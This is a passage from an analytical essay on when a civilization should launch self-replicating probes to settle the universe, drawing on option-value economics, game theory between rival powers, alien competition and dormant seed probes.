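where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. But a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety would have x = C/A, which makes the hazard proportional to A^(α − β). Since β is larger than α, the hazard falls as technology improves. Richer people are more willing to make this trade because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. The hazard may therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve.

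These models count against freezing technology, but a civilization could ban probe launches and still improve its vaccines, institutions and safeguards. A period of reflection that also halted growth would be much harder to defend.

Progress does not always reduce risk, even in these models. Some inventions are dangerous only when first tried. Running such experiments sooner leaves the total risk the same, whereas permanent stagnation avoids the later ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises this risk if crowding experiments together makes them disproportionately dangerous. Speeding up dangerous technology but not the matching safeguards can also turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Even so, the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the growth rate with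 the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version, a reader quotes Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats risk policy as one collective decision by the whole world. Rival governments may behave quite differently from a single planner. A civilization that could enforce a 10,000-year ban on launches would be closer to the model's planner, but only because it had concentrated so much power.

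### Who enforces the wait

Hanson worries that enforcing a long reflection would take something like a world government. This concern also bears on the hazard rate h, which by definition includes permanent tyranny. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes Ord's version of such a tyranny, a "world in chains" in which a global regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Such a regime could destroy most of the future's potential value even if it kept everyone alive.

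MacAskill's reasons for expecting lock-in apply as much to a waiting civilization as to a settled galaxy. If someone seized control of the enforcement agency once every thousand years, and each seizure had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the risk of losing everything over 10,000 years would rise by almost 10 percentage points. That is about ten times the risk from the original hazard of one in a million a year.

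The enforcers would also control the launchers. They could end the reflection at any time and send their own instructions to 20 billion galaxies, in which case the delay would cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. An immediate launch carries a similar risk, because today's most powerful groups would write the instructions. Again, only the difference between the two risks matters, and waiting helps if power is likely to be more widely shared later than it is now.

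Staying in one solar system makes both enforcement and tyranny easier. Gottlieb cites an estimate, drawn from the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can hold together only if messages can cross its territory within about three months and armies within about six. Light takes about seven hours to travel from the Sun to the inner Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune, but more than four years to reach the nearest star. A determined government could therefore reach dissidents anywhere in the solar system.

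Stone proposes several safeguards for a settled galaxy, and a solar system that is waiting to expand could use them too. One is a cap on how much energy and matter any group may own, set below what it would need to cause a disaster. To prevent launches, the cap would have to be strict. In the six-hour design, each probe takes only as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 14 millionths of a second, so a group with even a small part of a Dyson swarm could easily hide a launch. An enforcer would need more resources than anyone else, and Stone suggests that a council could oversee it. He admits that the enforcer might still become corrupt, drift from its original values or cause a disaster itself, and that its powers would be in deep tension with free will.

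Shared norms could replace the enforcer, with several groups joining forces against anyone who exceeded the cap. This would avoid putting a single ruler in charge, but a few groups that came to think the cap was foolish could pool their resources and break it. Stone expects this to happen often among billions of civilizations. A solar system with a dozen governments might do better, although they might struggle to keep an agreement for 10,000 years.

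Stone quotes a less intrusive proposal from Jacob Watts to build monitors into everyone's infrastructure. The monitors would look only for forbidden activity, delete all other recordings and alert other people instead of using force. This would protect privacy better than ordinary surveillance, but someone has to decide what is forbidden, and a government could use that power to suppress its critics.

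A settlement around another star would offer some protection against local war and disease, and also against tyranny at home, because no home government could easily control it. For the same reason, nobody at home could reliably stop the settlers from launching their own probes.

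## Waiting as an option: a model from investment theory

A civilization that waits to launch loses the chance to reach some galaxies and risks catastrophe in the meantime, but it may learn something. Economists have studied the same tradeoff for canals, forests and factories, and found that postponing an irreversible project can be better even when its expected return is positive, because going ahead now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Option value is the extra value of keeping that choice open.

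### Forests and factories

The idea began in environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can itself be a reason to restrict it. Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year and called the result the irreversibility effect, which doesn't depend on people disliking risk.

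Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. A government can develop a piece of land now, later or never, and development is permanent. Between the two periods it learns θ, which stands for everything it didn't know about the value of the land. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in each period, with 1 for developed land and 0 for wild land. Developing now is worth

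B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

where E means the average over everything the government might learn. Waiting is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

because the government picks the better use after learning θ. A government that ignored the chance to learn would pick whichever use looked better on average today. The option value is the difference:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

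This is never negative, since choosing with the answer in hand can't be worse on average than choosing without it.

The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a forest. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting one period and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190. Waiting to find out is worth 230, because the owner can then keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one.

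Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* sets out a parallel theory from the economics of business investment. Their basic example is a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 to build and a widget sells for 100 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to either 150 or 50, with equal chances, and the discount rate is 10%. A factory built today is worth 1,100 on average, so the firm expects a profit of 100. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has gone up, for a profit of 650. A 50% chance of 650 a year from now is worth about 295 today, nearly three times the expected profit from building now.

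Fisher argues that the two theories measure the same thing. The OECD chapter cites later work in which Traeger finds them distinct but closely related. The difference doesn't matter much for a launch.

### How long an investor should wait

A canal through the Everglades is the opening example of McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. A government can put off digging and change its mind later, but it can't restore the swamp. McDonald and Siegel therefore ask by how much the benefits should exceed the costs before anyone digs. Let V be the present value of the canal's benefits, which drifts unpredictably from year to year, and F the cost, including the lost recreation. The best rule is to build when V reaches

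V* = F · b / (b − 1)

where b is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²b(b − 1) + μb = ρ

Here σ measures how widely V swings in a year, μ is its expected growth rate and ρ is the discount rate, which must be larger than μ. If σ² is 0.02 (swings of about 14% a year), μ is zero and ρ is 2%, then b is 2 and the government should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. A project whose benefits equal its costs is still worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, because the benefits may rise and nobody has to build if they fall. McDonald and Siegel (1986) also conclude that, for reasonable values, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

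Greater uncertainty raises the threshold, but a risk that the project suddenly becomes worthless lowers it. McDonald and Siegel show that this risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the example, a 2% yearly chance of total loss lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.64 times the cost. For a waiting civilization, the corresponding risk is the hazard rate h.

The formula is hard to apply to a launch because F must include the loss of whatever else the same galaxies could have become, just as F for the canal included the swamp it destroyed. This loss makes up most of F, and it depends on which other instructions the civilization might have sent. If F covered only building the probes, which takes very little energy, V* would be almost zero and the civilization should launch as soon as the expected value was positive.

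### A launch in two periods

Suppose the reachable universe is worth 100 if the probes carry the right instructions and nothing otherwise. The government has two sets of instructions, A and B, and knows that exactly one is right. It gives A a 60% chance of being right, so launching with A now has an expected value of 60.

The government could reflect first. Suppose that reflection identifies the right file 70% of the time, whichever file that is, and that the government follows the verdict. If the wait carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, waiting is worth 0.99 × 70, or about 69. Galaxies receding out of reach over 10,000 years would reduce that value by only about 0.0001.

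The whole gain comes from changes of plan. In 54 of 100 cases, reflection favours A and the government launches the file it would have launched anyway. In the other 46 it switches to B, rightly in 28 and wrongly in 18, for a net gain of 10 percentage points. If reflection were right only 60% of the time, good and bad switches would be equally common and waiting would achieve nothing. Waiting therefore helps only if reflection is more reliable than the government's present guess, which cannot be assumed just because people would think for longer.

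Now suppose that a rival uses the wait to take 20% of the resources and produces nothing of value with them. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 69, or about 55, and launching now is better. In general, waiting wins when

(1 − H)(1 − s)q > p

where p is the chance that today's file is right, q is the chance after reflection, H is the chance of catastrophe during the wait and s is the share that a worthless rival takes. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting stops being worthwhile once the rival takes more than about 13%.

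| Case | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 60 | 69 |
| A rival takes 20% and produces nothing of value | 60 | 55 |
| A rival takes 20% and has an even chance of using it well | 60 | 65 |
| No rival, but a wrong file does harm worth −200 | 0 (stay home) | 18 |

Waiting becomes the better choice again if the rival has more than about a 23% chance of using its share well, because the gain from reflection then outweighs the loss of that share. The government may be tempted to put that chance at zero, since people tend to think poorly of their rivals' values, and this estimate alone could determine whether it should wait.

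In the last row, launching the wrong file fills the galaxies with something much worse than emptiness. Launching A now would have an expected value of −20, so the government would rather never launch. If it reflects first and the verdict favours A, it can be 78% confident in A and should launch. If the verdict favours B, it can be only 61% confident in B, which isn't enough to justify launching. Waiting is worth about 18, even though neither file was worth launching at the start.

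The LessWrong post *Pausing AI is positive expected value* makes a similar calculation about artificial superintelligence. It gives a 70% chance of a good outcome if developers pause until 2100 and 50% if they rush ahead in 2034. It values a good future at 10^26 dollars and a bad one at −10^18, so the expected value is about 7 × 10^25 dollars for pausing and 5 × 10^25 for rushing. With stakes this large, the answer depends almost entirely on the two percentages. If a pause would leave the odds at 50%, the calculation shows no benefit from it, however valuable a good future is.

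### What the argument needs

In this model, waiting is useful only if it produces information. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. On the simplest anti-realist view, there is no ignorance about values to resolve.

Waiting also helps only if the people who decide later act on what they learn. If the government reflects and then launches A regardless, perhaps because its voters are attached to it, waiting is worth 59.4 and the government has taken a 1% risk without any benefit. As Fisher puts it, the information is valuable only because the decision maker can still change the plan.

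The option to expand must also still be available after the delay. A rival, a catastrophe or, as Hanson feared, a period of reflection that never ends can eliminate it. In the model without a rival, a 15% chance of endless reflection would reduce the value of waiting from 69 to about 59, slightly less than the value of launching now.

The argument also assumes that a launch cannot be undone. McDonald and Siegel note that if investors could always recover their costs, waiting would have no value. The more reliably a government could recall or reprogram its probes, the less it would gain by delaying their launch.

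Even where all of this holds, option value may be a small part of the decision. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey about Clear Lake in Iowa, however, people valued the chance to learn more for a year before committing to cleaner water at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement itself, though the survey had only 158 respondents.

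### Why moral questions are not like prices

The widget firm will learn next year's price just by waiting. Moral uncertainty doesn't resolve by itself, and there is no date by which it is sure to be resolved. Worse, the government only learns what its own citizens conclude, not the correct answer, and it may not know how reliable their conclusion is.

This weakens the guarantee that option value is never negative, which assumes that people interpret what they learn correctly. Suppose the government believes reflection is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 55%. It will follow the verdict and end up with the right file 55% of the time, so it would have done better to launch A without further reflection. A government that knew the true figure would ignore a verdict for B, and its only loss would come from the 1% risk. Propaganda and fashion are more dangerous than ignorance because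 they can make people confident enough to abandon a better plan.

Waiting is also irreversible, which the simple factory example leaves out. In an example from Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), a government can spend $2 billion now to stop a flow of pollution, or it can let the pollution build up for ten years until it knows whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Pindyck calculates that waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected spending and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, so waiting comes out $87 million better. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the extra damage rises to $1.492 billion and acting at once is better.

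Galaxies that recede out of reach are a permanent loss, like pollution that never clears, but at the rate Ord gives, too few are lost to have much effect on whether to wait. The loss of territory to a rival's settlements could be just as permanent and much larger.

Pindyck also finds that widening the range of possible damage from $10–$30 to $0–$40 raises the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million. This advantage comes only from the case where damage turns out to be low, because only then would the government regret having spent the money. A civilization could likewise ask what it might discover through reflection that would make it regret having launched. If it can't think of anything plausible, the case for waiting is weaker, although people in past centuries would also have had trouble naming the discoveries that would make them regret their choices.

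People may learn some things, such as how settlers' values change in isolation, only by expanding into space. A model in which the decision maker just waits for news leaves out this kind of learning, so it can overstate the value of waiting.

### Launching in stages

A firm that is unsure about a market can open one shop before it opens a hundred. *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value* treats such staging as a form of flexibility, which lets a company expand if things go well and retreat to limit its losses if they don't. Similarly, a civilization could settle one nearby star, watch what happens and decide about the other galaxies later.

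Suppose the government commits 1% of the reachable resources to a trial with file A, and what it learns raises the reliability of reflection from 70% to 75%. The trial is worth 0.6 and the remaining 99% is worth about 73.5, for a total of about 74, compared with 69 for waiting at home. If the government learns nothing from the trial, the total is only 0.1 lower than without a trial. A real trial could use an even smaller share of the resources, since a single star is far less than 1% of what is in reach.

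The danger of a trial is that settlers with factories can build probes and could send file A everywhere before the reflection ends, which would bring the value back down to 60. If the chance of that is more than about one in three, the government would do better to keep everyone at home. Business experience is a poor guide here because a trial shop can't open the other ninety-nine branches on its own.

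Timing also limits what the government can learn from staging. A settlement ten light-years away could report on its first few generations within a century or two. To learn how values drift over a million years, the government would have to wait a million years, and with a hazard of one in a million per year, it would have a 63% chance of suffering a catastrophe before then. Staging can help answer questions about a settlement's first few centuries, but people worry most about what happens long afterwards.

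### When the wrong people decide later

Option value is also a popular argument for preventing human extinction, since a surviving humanity can always decide later that it should not have expanded. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds with Gloor's point about the long reflection, that the worst futures are unlikely to contain people able and willing to stop. The post quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, including misaligned AI. Such agents would make worse decisions about space than people could make today.

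The launch model includes this problem in the 70% without showing it separately. Suppose there is an 80% chance that careful people will be in charge after the wait, and that they choose the right file seven times out of eight. In the other 20% of cases, bad rulers take over and launch something worthless. The overall chance of launching the right file is still 70%. But if the chance of bad rulers is above about 31%, launching now is better. And if bad rulers would create misery worth −100, even a 20% chance of them reduces the value of waiting to about 50.

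This is a serious objection to assuming that later decisions will be wiser, but it doesn't show that the government should hurry. A commenter points out that the post criticizes using option value as an argument against extinction, and doesn't show that keeping options open is useless in general. Gloor, whom the post also quotes, thinks some of the argument survives because later generations will know more about the world and may discover considerations nobody has thought of yet.

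An early launch protects the galaxies from bad successors only if today's rulers are better than their successors are likely to be, and bad rulers would be as sure as good ones that they are better. DiGiovanni also writes in the post that settlers who left before proper reflection might be too far apart to coordinate on preventing suffering, so an early launch could remove one of the remaining checks.

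The better response to the objection is to make it more likely that careful people will be in charge. Raising that chance from 80% to 90% would add almost nine points to the value of waiting, nearly as much as the original gain from reflection.

Another commenter on the post argues that option value works best when the person who waits is also the one who decides later, and that humanity is a very different agent. People might reflect carefully and still endorse harsh punishment or accept enormous suffering for some greater good. Each party in the government would therefore judge the wait by its own standards. A party that holds office now and expects to lose the argument over the next thousand years has a strong reason to launch this year, even if it fully accepts the model.

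### What competition does to the value of waiting

Competition between parties or governments can destroy option value that a single decision maker would have. When many firms can make the same investment, each invests earlier for fear that the others will take the market, and in some models they invest as soon as the project barely breaks even. But Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reports Weeds's finding that both firms in a research race hold back when the uncertainty is great enough.

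This theory has rarely been applied to existential risk, and mostly to AI rather than space. Tan mentions a model by Naudé and Gries that treats the development of artificial general intelligence as an irreversible investment by a single actor. Tan's own model adds a competitor and a disaster that would ruin both. In outline, suppose that the first to deploy gets W, the other gets S, and each deployment has a chance k of a disaster that costs everyone D. Going first is worth W − kD, and waiting while the rival goes first is worth S − kD. The difference is W − S, which does not depend on D, so even a very large disaster gives neither side a reason to wait if its rival will go ahead anyway. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which rational players go ahead although they expect to lose by it.

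Tan suggests that the weaponization of space might have the same structure. A launch would have that structure if the main danger were something like vacuum decay, which would destroy the rival's galaxies along with everyone else's. But mistaken instructions mostly damage the galaxies that the sender claims. That loss doesn't cancel, so a government that cares about what happens there still has a reason to get the instructions right.

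The cancellation also depends on the rival going ahead whatever the other side does. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon studied the choice before a race has begun and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that are already racing and would each stop if the other did. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes past a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first can't count on its rival to notice and follow in time.

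## Two rivals who can both launch

Suppose two powers on Earth hold different values, and each has a launcher and its own file of instructions. Both would rather spend a few centuries reflecting than have both sides launch this year. Whether they manage to wait depends on how much each could gain by launching alone and how much it could lose by waiting while the other launches.

### Greed and fear

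Suppose that filling the whole reachable universe with the right instructions is worth 100 to a power. Assume for now that a power launching alone takes everything, that two powers launching together get half each, and that each counts the other's galaxies as worthless. The table shows one power's expected payoff, leaving out the risk of catastrophe during the wait.

| What happens | Reflection raises the chance of a right file from 60% to 70% | Reflection raises it from 30% to 90% |
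|---|---|---|
| Both wait, then launch together | 35 | 45 |
| This power launches alone | 60 | 30 |
| Only the rival launches | 0 | 0 |
| Both launch now | 30 | 15 |

With the smaller gain from reflection, launching is better whatever the rival does, so both launch and get 30 each when they could have had 35. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the larger gain, neither power wants to launch while the other waits, because 45 is more than 30. But a power that expects its rival to launch should launch too, because 15 is more than 0. Fear alone then starts the race once each side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to launch.

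If the lone launcher takes only a share a of the universe, the temptation shrinks. With p and q again standing for the chance of a right file today and after reflection, a mutual wait is stable when

q/2 ≥ a · p

and waiting is the better reply even to a rival's launch when

(1 − a) · q ≥ p/2

With the 60% and 70% figures, whatever the rival does, waiting is better if a is below about 57% and launching is better if a is above about 58%. Trust matters only between those two values, so the main thing to find out is how much of the universe a head start would capture. If both powers' probes fly at the same speed from the same solar system, a probe that leaves a day earlier arrives everywhere a day earlier, which looks like a reason to set a at 100%.

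### How the richer side can pre-empt the other

Sandberg modelled this race for two groups whose technology is mature enough to turn matter directly into energy. A group builds probes from a fraction f of its matter and uses the rest to launch them, which gives a speed of

v = c · √(1 − f²)

Suppose the weaker group puts half its matter into probes, which then travel at 87% of light speed. A group with twice as much matter can build the same probes from a quarter of it and send them at 97%. The stronger group could leave 120 years after its rival and still reach a star 1,000 light-years away first, or leave 300,000 years later and still reach Andromeda first. Sandberg concludes that the group with more resources pre-empts the other completely, as long as it can see what the other is doing.

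This gives the stronger power a reason to wait, because it can respond if its rival launches. The weaker power could concentrate on a few good targets and send fewer, faster probes, but an opponent who noticed would do the same. Sandberg observes that the richer side wins if both wait until their technology is mature, so the weaker one may prefer to launch early and in secret.

Extra matter stops helping once probes reach the speed at which dust and radiation would destroy them. At 87% of light speed, interstellar gas delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre to the front of a probe, more than thirty times as much as sunlight at Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster. When both sides are at the limit, leaving first matters again, and a richer group can only send more probes, which Sandberg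 compares to lottery tickets.

In the 200-light-year race described earlier, the weaker group won by gathering nearby resources first. That worked only because the richer group neglected to claim the same systems, which Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. A competent opponent would claim them too, so the strategy is likely to start a race for the nearest stars, where a late response helps least. At the speeds given above, the stronger power would have only about six months to respond to a launch towards Alpha Centauri.

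All of this assumes that nobody takes a system that someone else has claimed. Sandberg assumes this because a defender who can convert matter into energy can burn everything in the system before an invader gets it, so the invader loses whatever it used in the attack. He grants that this would not deter an invader who wants something other than resources.

### How much delay a lead buys

If one power can build working probes ten years before its rival, it can spend nearly all ten years improving its file, provided it knows how long its lead is. If it overestimates its lead, it may lose everything. If it underestimates its lead, it will launch with a worse file than it could have had.

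While probes are still improving, a later, slightly faster one can overtake an earlier one on the way to distant galaxies, so a rival's first launch isn't necessarily a reason to panic. Sandberg therefore expects rational competitors to hold back until their technology matures. The main exception is a stealthy launch by the weaker side.

Once speeds have levelled off, a late starter can't overtake the first launcher, but it can arrive soon after. Sandberg and Armstrong estimated that a newly reached system takes about 40 years to become useful. If a power detects a launch and responds within a year, its probes land when the first arrivals have been building for at most a year. It is unknown whether such a young settlement could keep them out. If it couldn't, the first launcher's share might be much closer to half than to 100%, and waiting might be stable after all. That stability would depend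 on the threat of a fight in every galaxy, which neither side should want to carry out.

### What a race does to the instructions

Engineers may develop the fastest possible probe long before anyone settles the moral questions about how to use it. A power racing a rival then has to launch with whatever values it has, and it will probably have used most of its computers to beat the rival rather than to work out what the probes should build.

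A power could choose to lose such a race. Suppose it thinks that a hurried file has a 1% chance of being right and a carefully written one 70%. Taking the whole universe now then has an expected value of 1% of the best outcome, while arriving late and getting 2% of the universe has an expected value of 1.4%. Few governments would find it easy to give up 98% of the universe because of that calculation, especially if they thought the rival would use it for something terrible.

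Racing might also change who the settlers are. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send out "seeds" from one star to the next. A colony with resources R launches seeds that cost C each, and A of them must leave for one to survive the trip, so the number of new colonies it founds is

G = R / (C · A)

If G is above 1 at the frontier, a colony can give up some of that growth for speed, by leaving sooner or flying further. Colonies that do so pull ahead, and this continues until each frontier colony has traded away all the growth it can and replaces itself only once on average. Descendants who fall behind but keep the same preferences rush after the frontier instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

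The model needs many generations, independent colonies whose values vary, and no enforceable property in empty systems. Sandberg points out that the six-hour design has few generations for selection to act on. Probes could also carry instructions for what to do after the expansion with very little delay. If storing those instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be about four days behind after ten billion light-years, far less than the delays from dust and bad luck. Settlers who want happy lives could expand as fast as anyone and start creating those lives once there was nowhere further to go.

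Even Hanson's expanders don't leave home at the first opportunity. If seeds face a constant risk per light-year, a colony does better to wait until growth at home has begun to slow before launching them. He infers that descendants with such preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest while economic growth was still speeding up. This result applies to colonists at the leading edge of a wave of expansion, not to two powers sharing one launch site.

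Carlsmith (2025), in a talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, separates two problems that a race can cause. In the first, everybody burns resources to go faster but would prefer to slow down. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this problem, because all sides want an agreement. The second comes from "locusts", agents who value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even someone who only wants paperclips would agree to stop doing that, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn the galaxy.

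How serious this is depends on whether wasting resources makes a competitor faster. If dust and radiation limit everyone to about the same speed, burning a galaxy gains almost nothing. If it made the locusts 1% faster, they would reach a galaxy ten billion light-years away about 100 million years before their rivals. Carlsmith adds that ruthless competitors may have other advantages, such as being willing to lie or not stopping to ask whether their methods cause suffering. He thinks a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds, since anything that builds spaceships has to be intelligent and might be conscious, but he still finds it plausible that unconstrained competition would be really bad.

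### Whether settlers could keep what they take

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) makes the case for defence dominance described earlier. It assumes that both sides are technologically mature, equally capable and equally paranoid, and it rules out surprises in physics such as faster-than-light travel. Wiblin adds that a defender who scatters among moving habitats for safety uses energy less efficiently than one with an orderly swarm around each star, even when nobody attacks.

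Two powers in one solar system meet hardly any of these conditions. Their cities and solar collectors follow predictable orbits, and each power is within easy reach of the other's weapons. If one launched probes, its rival could still threaten to punish it at home. That threat might keep the peace, or it might start a war before any probe arrived.

Young settlements are in a similar position. In *Colder War*, Gwern describes interstellar attackers that travel so close to light speed that a solar system's inhabitants see them too late. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence wins in space, and notes that if they are wrong, peaceful settlers would have to match the arsenals of locusts, who would enjoy the arms race. An article in Nautilus argues, partly from international relations theory, that colonizing the universe could make human annihilation more likely.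 *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the same author, calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed.

If defence is strong, the first power to claim territory can keep it permanently, which is a reason to hurry. If defence is weak, a head start is worth less, but a rival's growth is more frightening. The rivals therefore have a reason to race in either case. The argument that defenders have the advantage is also weakest for the first decades after landing, which matter most to a power deciding whether to launch today.

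### Alien rivals

A head start would not give aliens every galaxy, because they would start from somewhere else. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) calculates where the border would fall between two civilizations if they expand at the same speed and each keeps the galaxies it reaches first. In the case he studies most closely, one civilization sees another just starting to expand and launches at once.

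If the other civilization's probes travel at 90% of light speed from three billion light-years away, their frontier is already within 300 million light-years by the time the light arrives. Olson's formulas give the following results for that starting distance. The last two columns show how much of its remaining territory the second civilization would lose by waiting.

| Speed of both sides | Distance to the alien frontier at launch | Territory left, compared with having no rival | Lost by waiting a century | Lost by waiting a million years |
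|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.5 billion light-years | 35% | 1 part in 22 million | 0.05% |
| 75% | 750 million light-years | 16% | 1 part in 9 million | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 million light-years | 6% | 1 part in 3 million | 0.3% |
| 99% | 30 million light-years | 0.6% | 1 part in 300,000 | 3% |

Better technology can hurt the latecomer. Above about 75% of light speed, a higher speed limit for both sides leaves the latecomer with fewer galaxies in absolute terms, because the first mover gains more. If the latecomer sees two first movers 90 degrees apart in the sky, each three billion light-years away, it will be enclosed on every side at any speed limit above about 76% of light speed.

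Astronomers haven't found an expanding civilization, but that isn't very reassuring. Olson notes that the faster aliens expand, the less time there is between seeing them and meeting them, so we are least likely to have warning of the most dangerous rivals.

The grabby-aliens model, which Robin Hanson and three colleagues published in 2021, estimates how many unseen rivals there are. It starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe. If expanding civilizations will soon fill most of space, later species like ours will have nowhere to evolve, so our early appearance is less surprising. The model suggests that we could meet one of these civilizations in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

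If equally fast aliens surround us on all sides, and we would meet them T years after launching now, then delaying by d years loses us about 1.5 · d/T of our eventual territory, ignoring the expansion of space. Over the model's range, we lose between one part in 13 million and one part in 1.3 million by waiting a century, and between 0.08% and 0.8% by waiting a million years. Carlsmith distrusts the model's elaborate reasoning and thinks the most natural explanation for an empty sky is that life is extremely rare. If no aliens are within reach, we lose no territory to them by waiting.

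Aliens therefore increase the loss from delay, but not by enough to justify hurrying by a century. At a hazard rate of one in a million a year, waiting a century carries a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, which is about 30 times the loss in the worst row of the table. A rival on Earth, however, could take everything within that century.

### Ways out of the race

The two powers could agree in advance on who gets which galaxies, but a stronger power may refuse an equal split. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning a race and taking everything. With the 60% file, racing is worth 48 to it and 12 to its rival. If both reflect first and use the 70% file, an equal split gives each 35, which is less than the 48 the stronger side expects from racing. An 80/20 split gives them 56 and 14, so both gain. Dividing the galaxies in proportion to each side's chance of winning is always better for both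 than racing, provided that reflection improves the files and waiting is safe.

Both powers would still be tempted to cheat under such a deal, because a successful secret launch is worth 60. Suppose that a power caught preparing one loses its whole share. The stronger power, which would lose 56, will keep the agreement if the chance of being caught is above about 7%. The weaker power would lose only 14, so the chance must be above about 77%. Under an equal split, 42% would be enough for both. Inspections therefore don't need to be as reliable if the stronger power accepts a smaller share, and a government worried about secret launches might find that worthwhile.

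Inspectors would have to watch the launchers as well as the sky. If one side can send faster probes than its rival, it can discover a launch towards a distant galaxy decades late and still respond in time. Once both sides' probes travel at the maximum possible speed, each side has to find the other's launcher before anyone uses it or respond to a launch almost immediately.

The powers could also write one file together. If each thinks the joint version is at least 86% as good as its own, waiting and sending that version everywhere is worth more to each than launching alone and taking the whole universe today. Agreeing is easier if they want different things. One may care about people living around the stars now, and the other about computation in the distant future, when the universe is colder. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10^30, so a patient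 partner would gain enormously from an agreement to leave most matter untouched.

Neither shares nor trade would satisfy a locust. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require preventing anyone from creating such agents or letting them grow powerful, but the control this would require frightens him because it could end in tyranny or stagnation. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the kinds of settlers who fill the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg warns that agreements become impossible to enforce over large distances, so the two powers would have to settle their ground rules while they can still reach each other's probes.

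## Dormant probes that hold resources and wait for instructions

Two powers racing to claim the same galaxies could still take their time deciding how to use them. Each could send dormant seed probes that would guard their targets but leave them undeveloped until instructions arrived. In the earlier example, two powers that launched immediately got 30 each, because each used a file with a 60% chance of being right. With dormant probes, they could split the universe now, finish reflecting, and then transmit the file with a 70% chance of being right, for 35 each. Neither would have to trust the other to delay its launch, but both would depend on their probes to hold what they had claimed.

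### From launch to development

The plan has seven steps:

1. The home civilization launches probes that carry building software and some standing rules, but no final plan for what to build.
2. Each probe brakes and lands on an asteroid or another small body.
3. It sets up a power supply, repair equipment and, if it has more than one star to hold, copies of itself.
4. It builds a receiver and points it at home.
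5. It watches for rivals and keeps them off the site.
6. When a message arrives, it checks that the sender had the authority to send it.
7. It develops the site as the message directs.

Most of these steps come from separate sources. The online encyclopedia daviddarling.info describes a von Neumann probe as a universal machine that can do any job at its destination if its makers transmit the instructions. As technology improved at home, they could reprogram a distant probe to build faster engines. The idea of a guard comes from a 2008 survey of probe types on the blog Sentient Developments, which credits Sandberg with the idea of police probes. These would spread from star to star, stockpile defences and wait quietly for a threat. The survey also mentions the fictional dormant probe in Carl Sagan's *Contact* that starts transmitting when a radio signal from Earth reaches it.

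In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines small spacecraft carrying tiny robots and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people in all areas. On arrival they would build an industrial base and a radio telescope array "in order to receive further instructions". He mentions this only in passing, to show how soon settlement might begin. His probes would build up their industry without waiting for approval, whereas a dormant probe would have to stop much sooner.

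How early a dormant probe must start building depends on how much it has to guard. A probe beside one star can hold only that star. To hold a galaxy, it would have to copy itself to most of the other stars, and in the six-hour design that means building a swarm of solar collectors. Holding a whole galaxy therefore takes a lot of construction before any instructions arrive, even if the probes do nothing else with it.

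### How long home can keep thinking

The plan works because radio travels faster than probes. If v is the probe's speed as a share of light speed, the probe takes D/v years to travel D light-years, and a message takes D years. A message sent t years after the launch still arrives first when

t < D · (1/v − 1)

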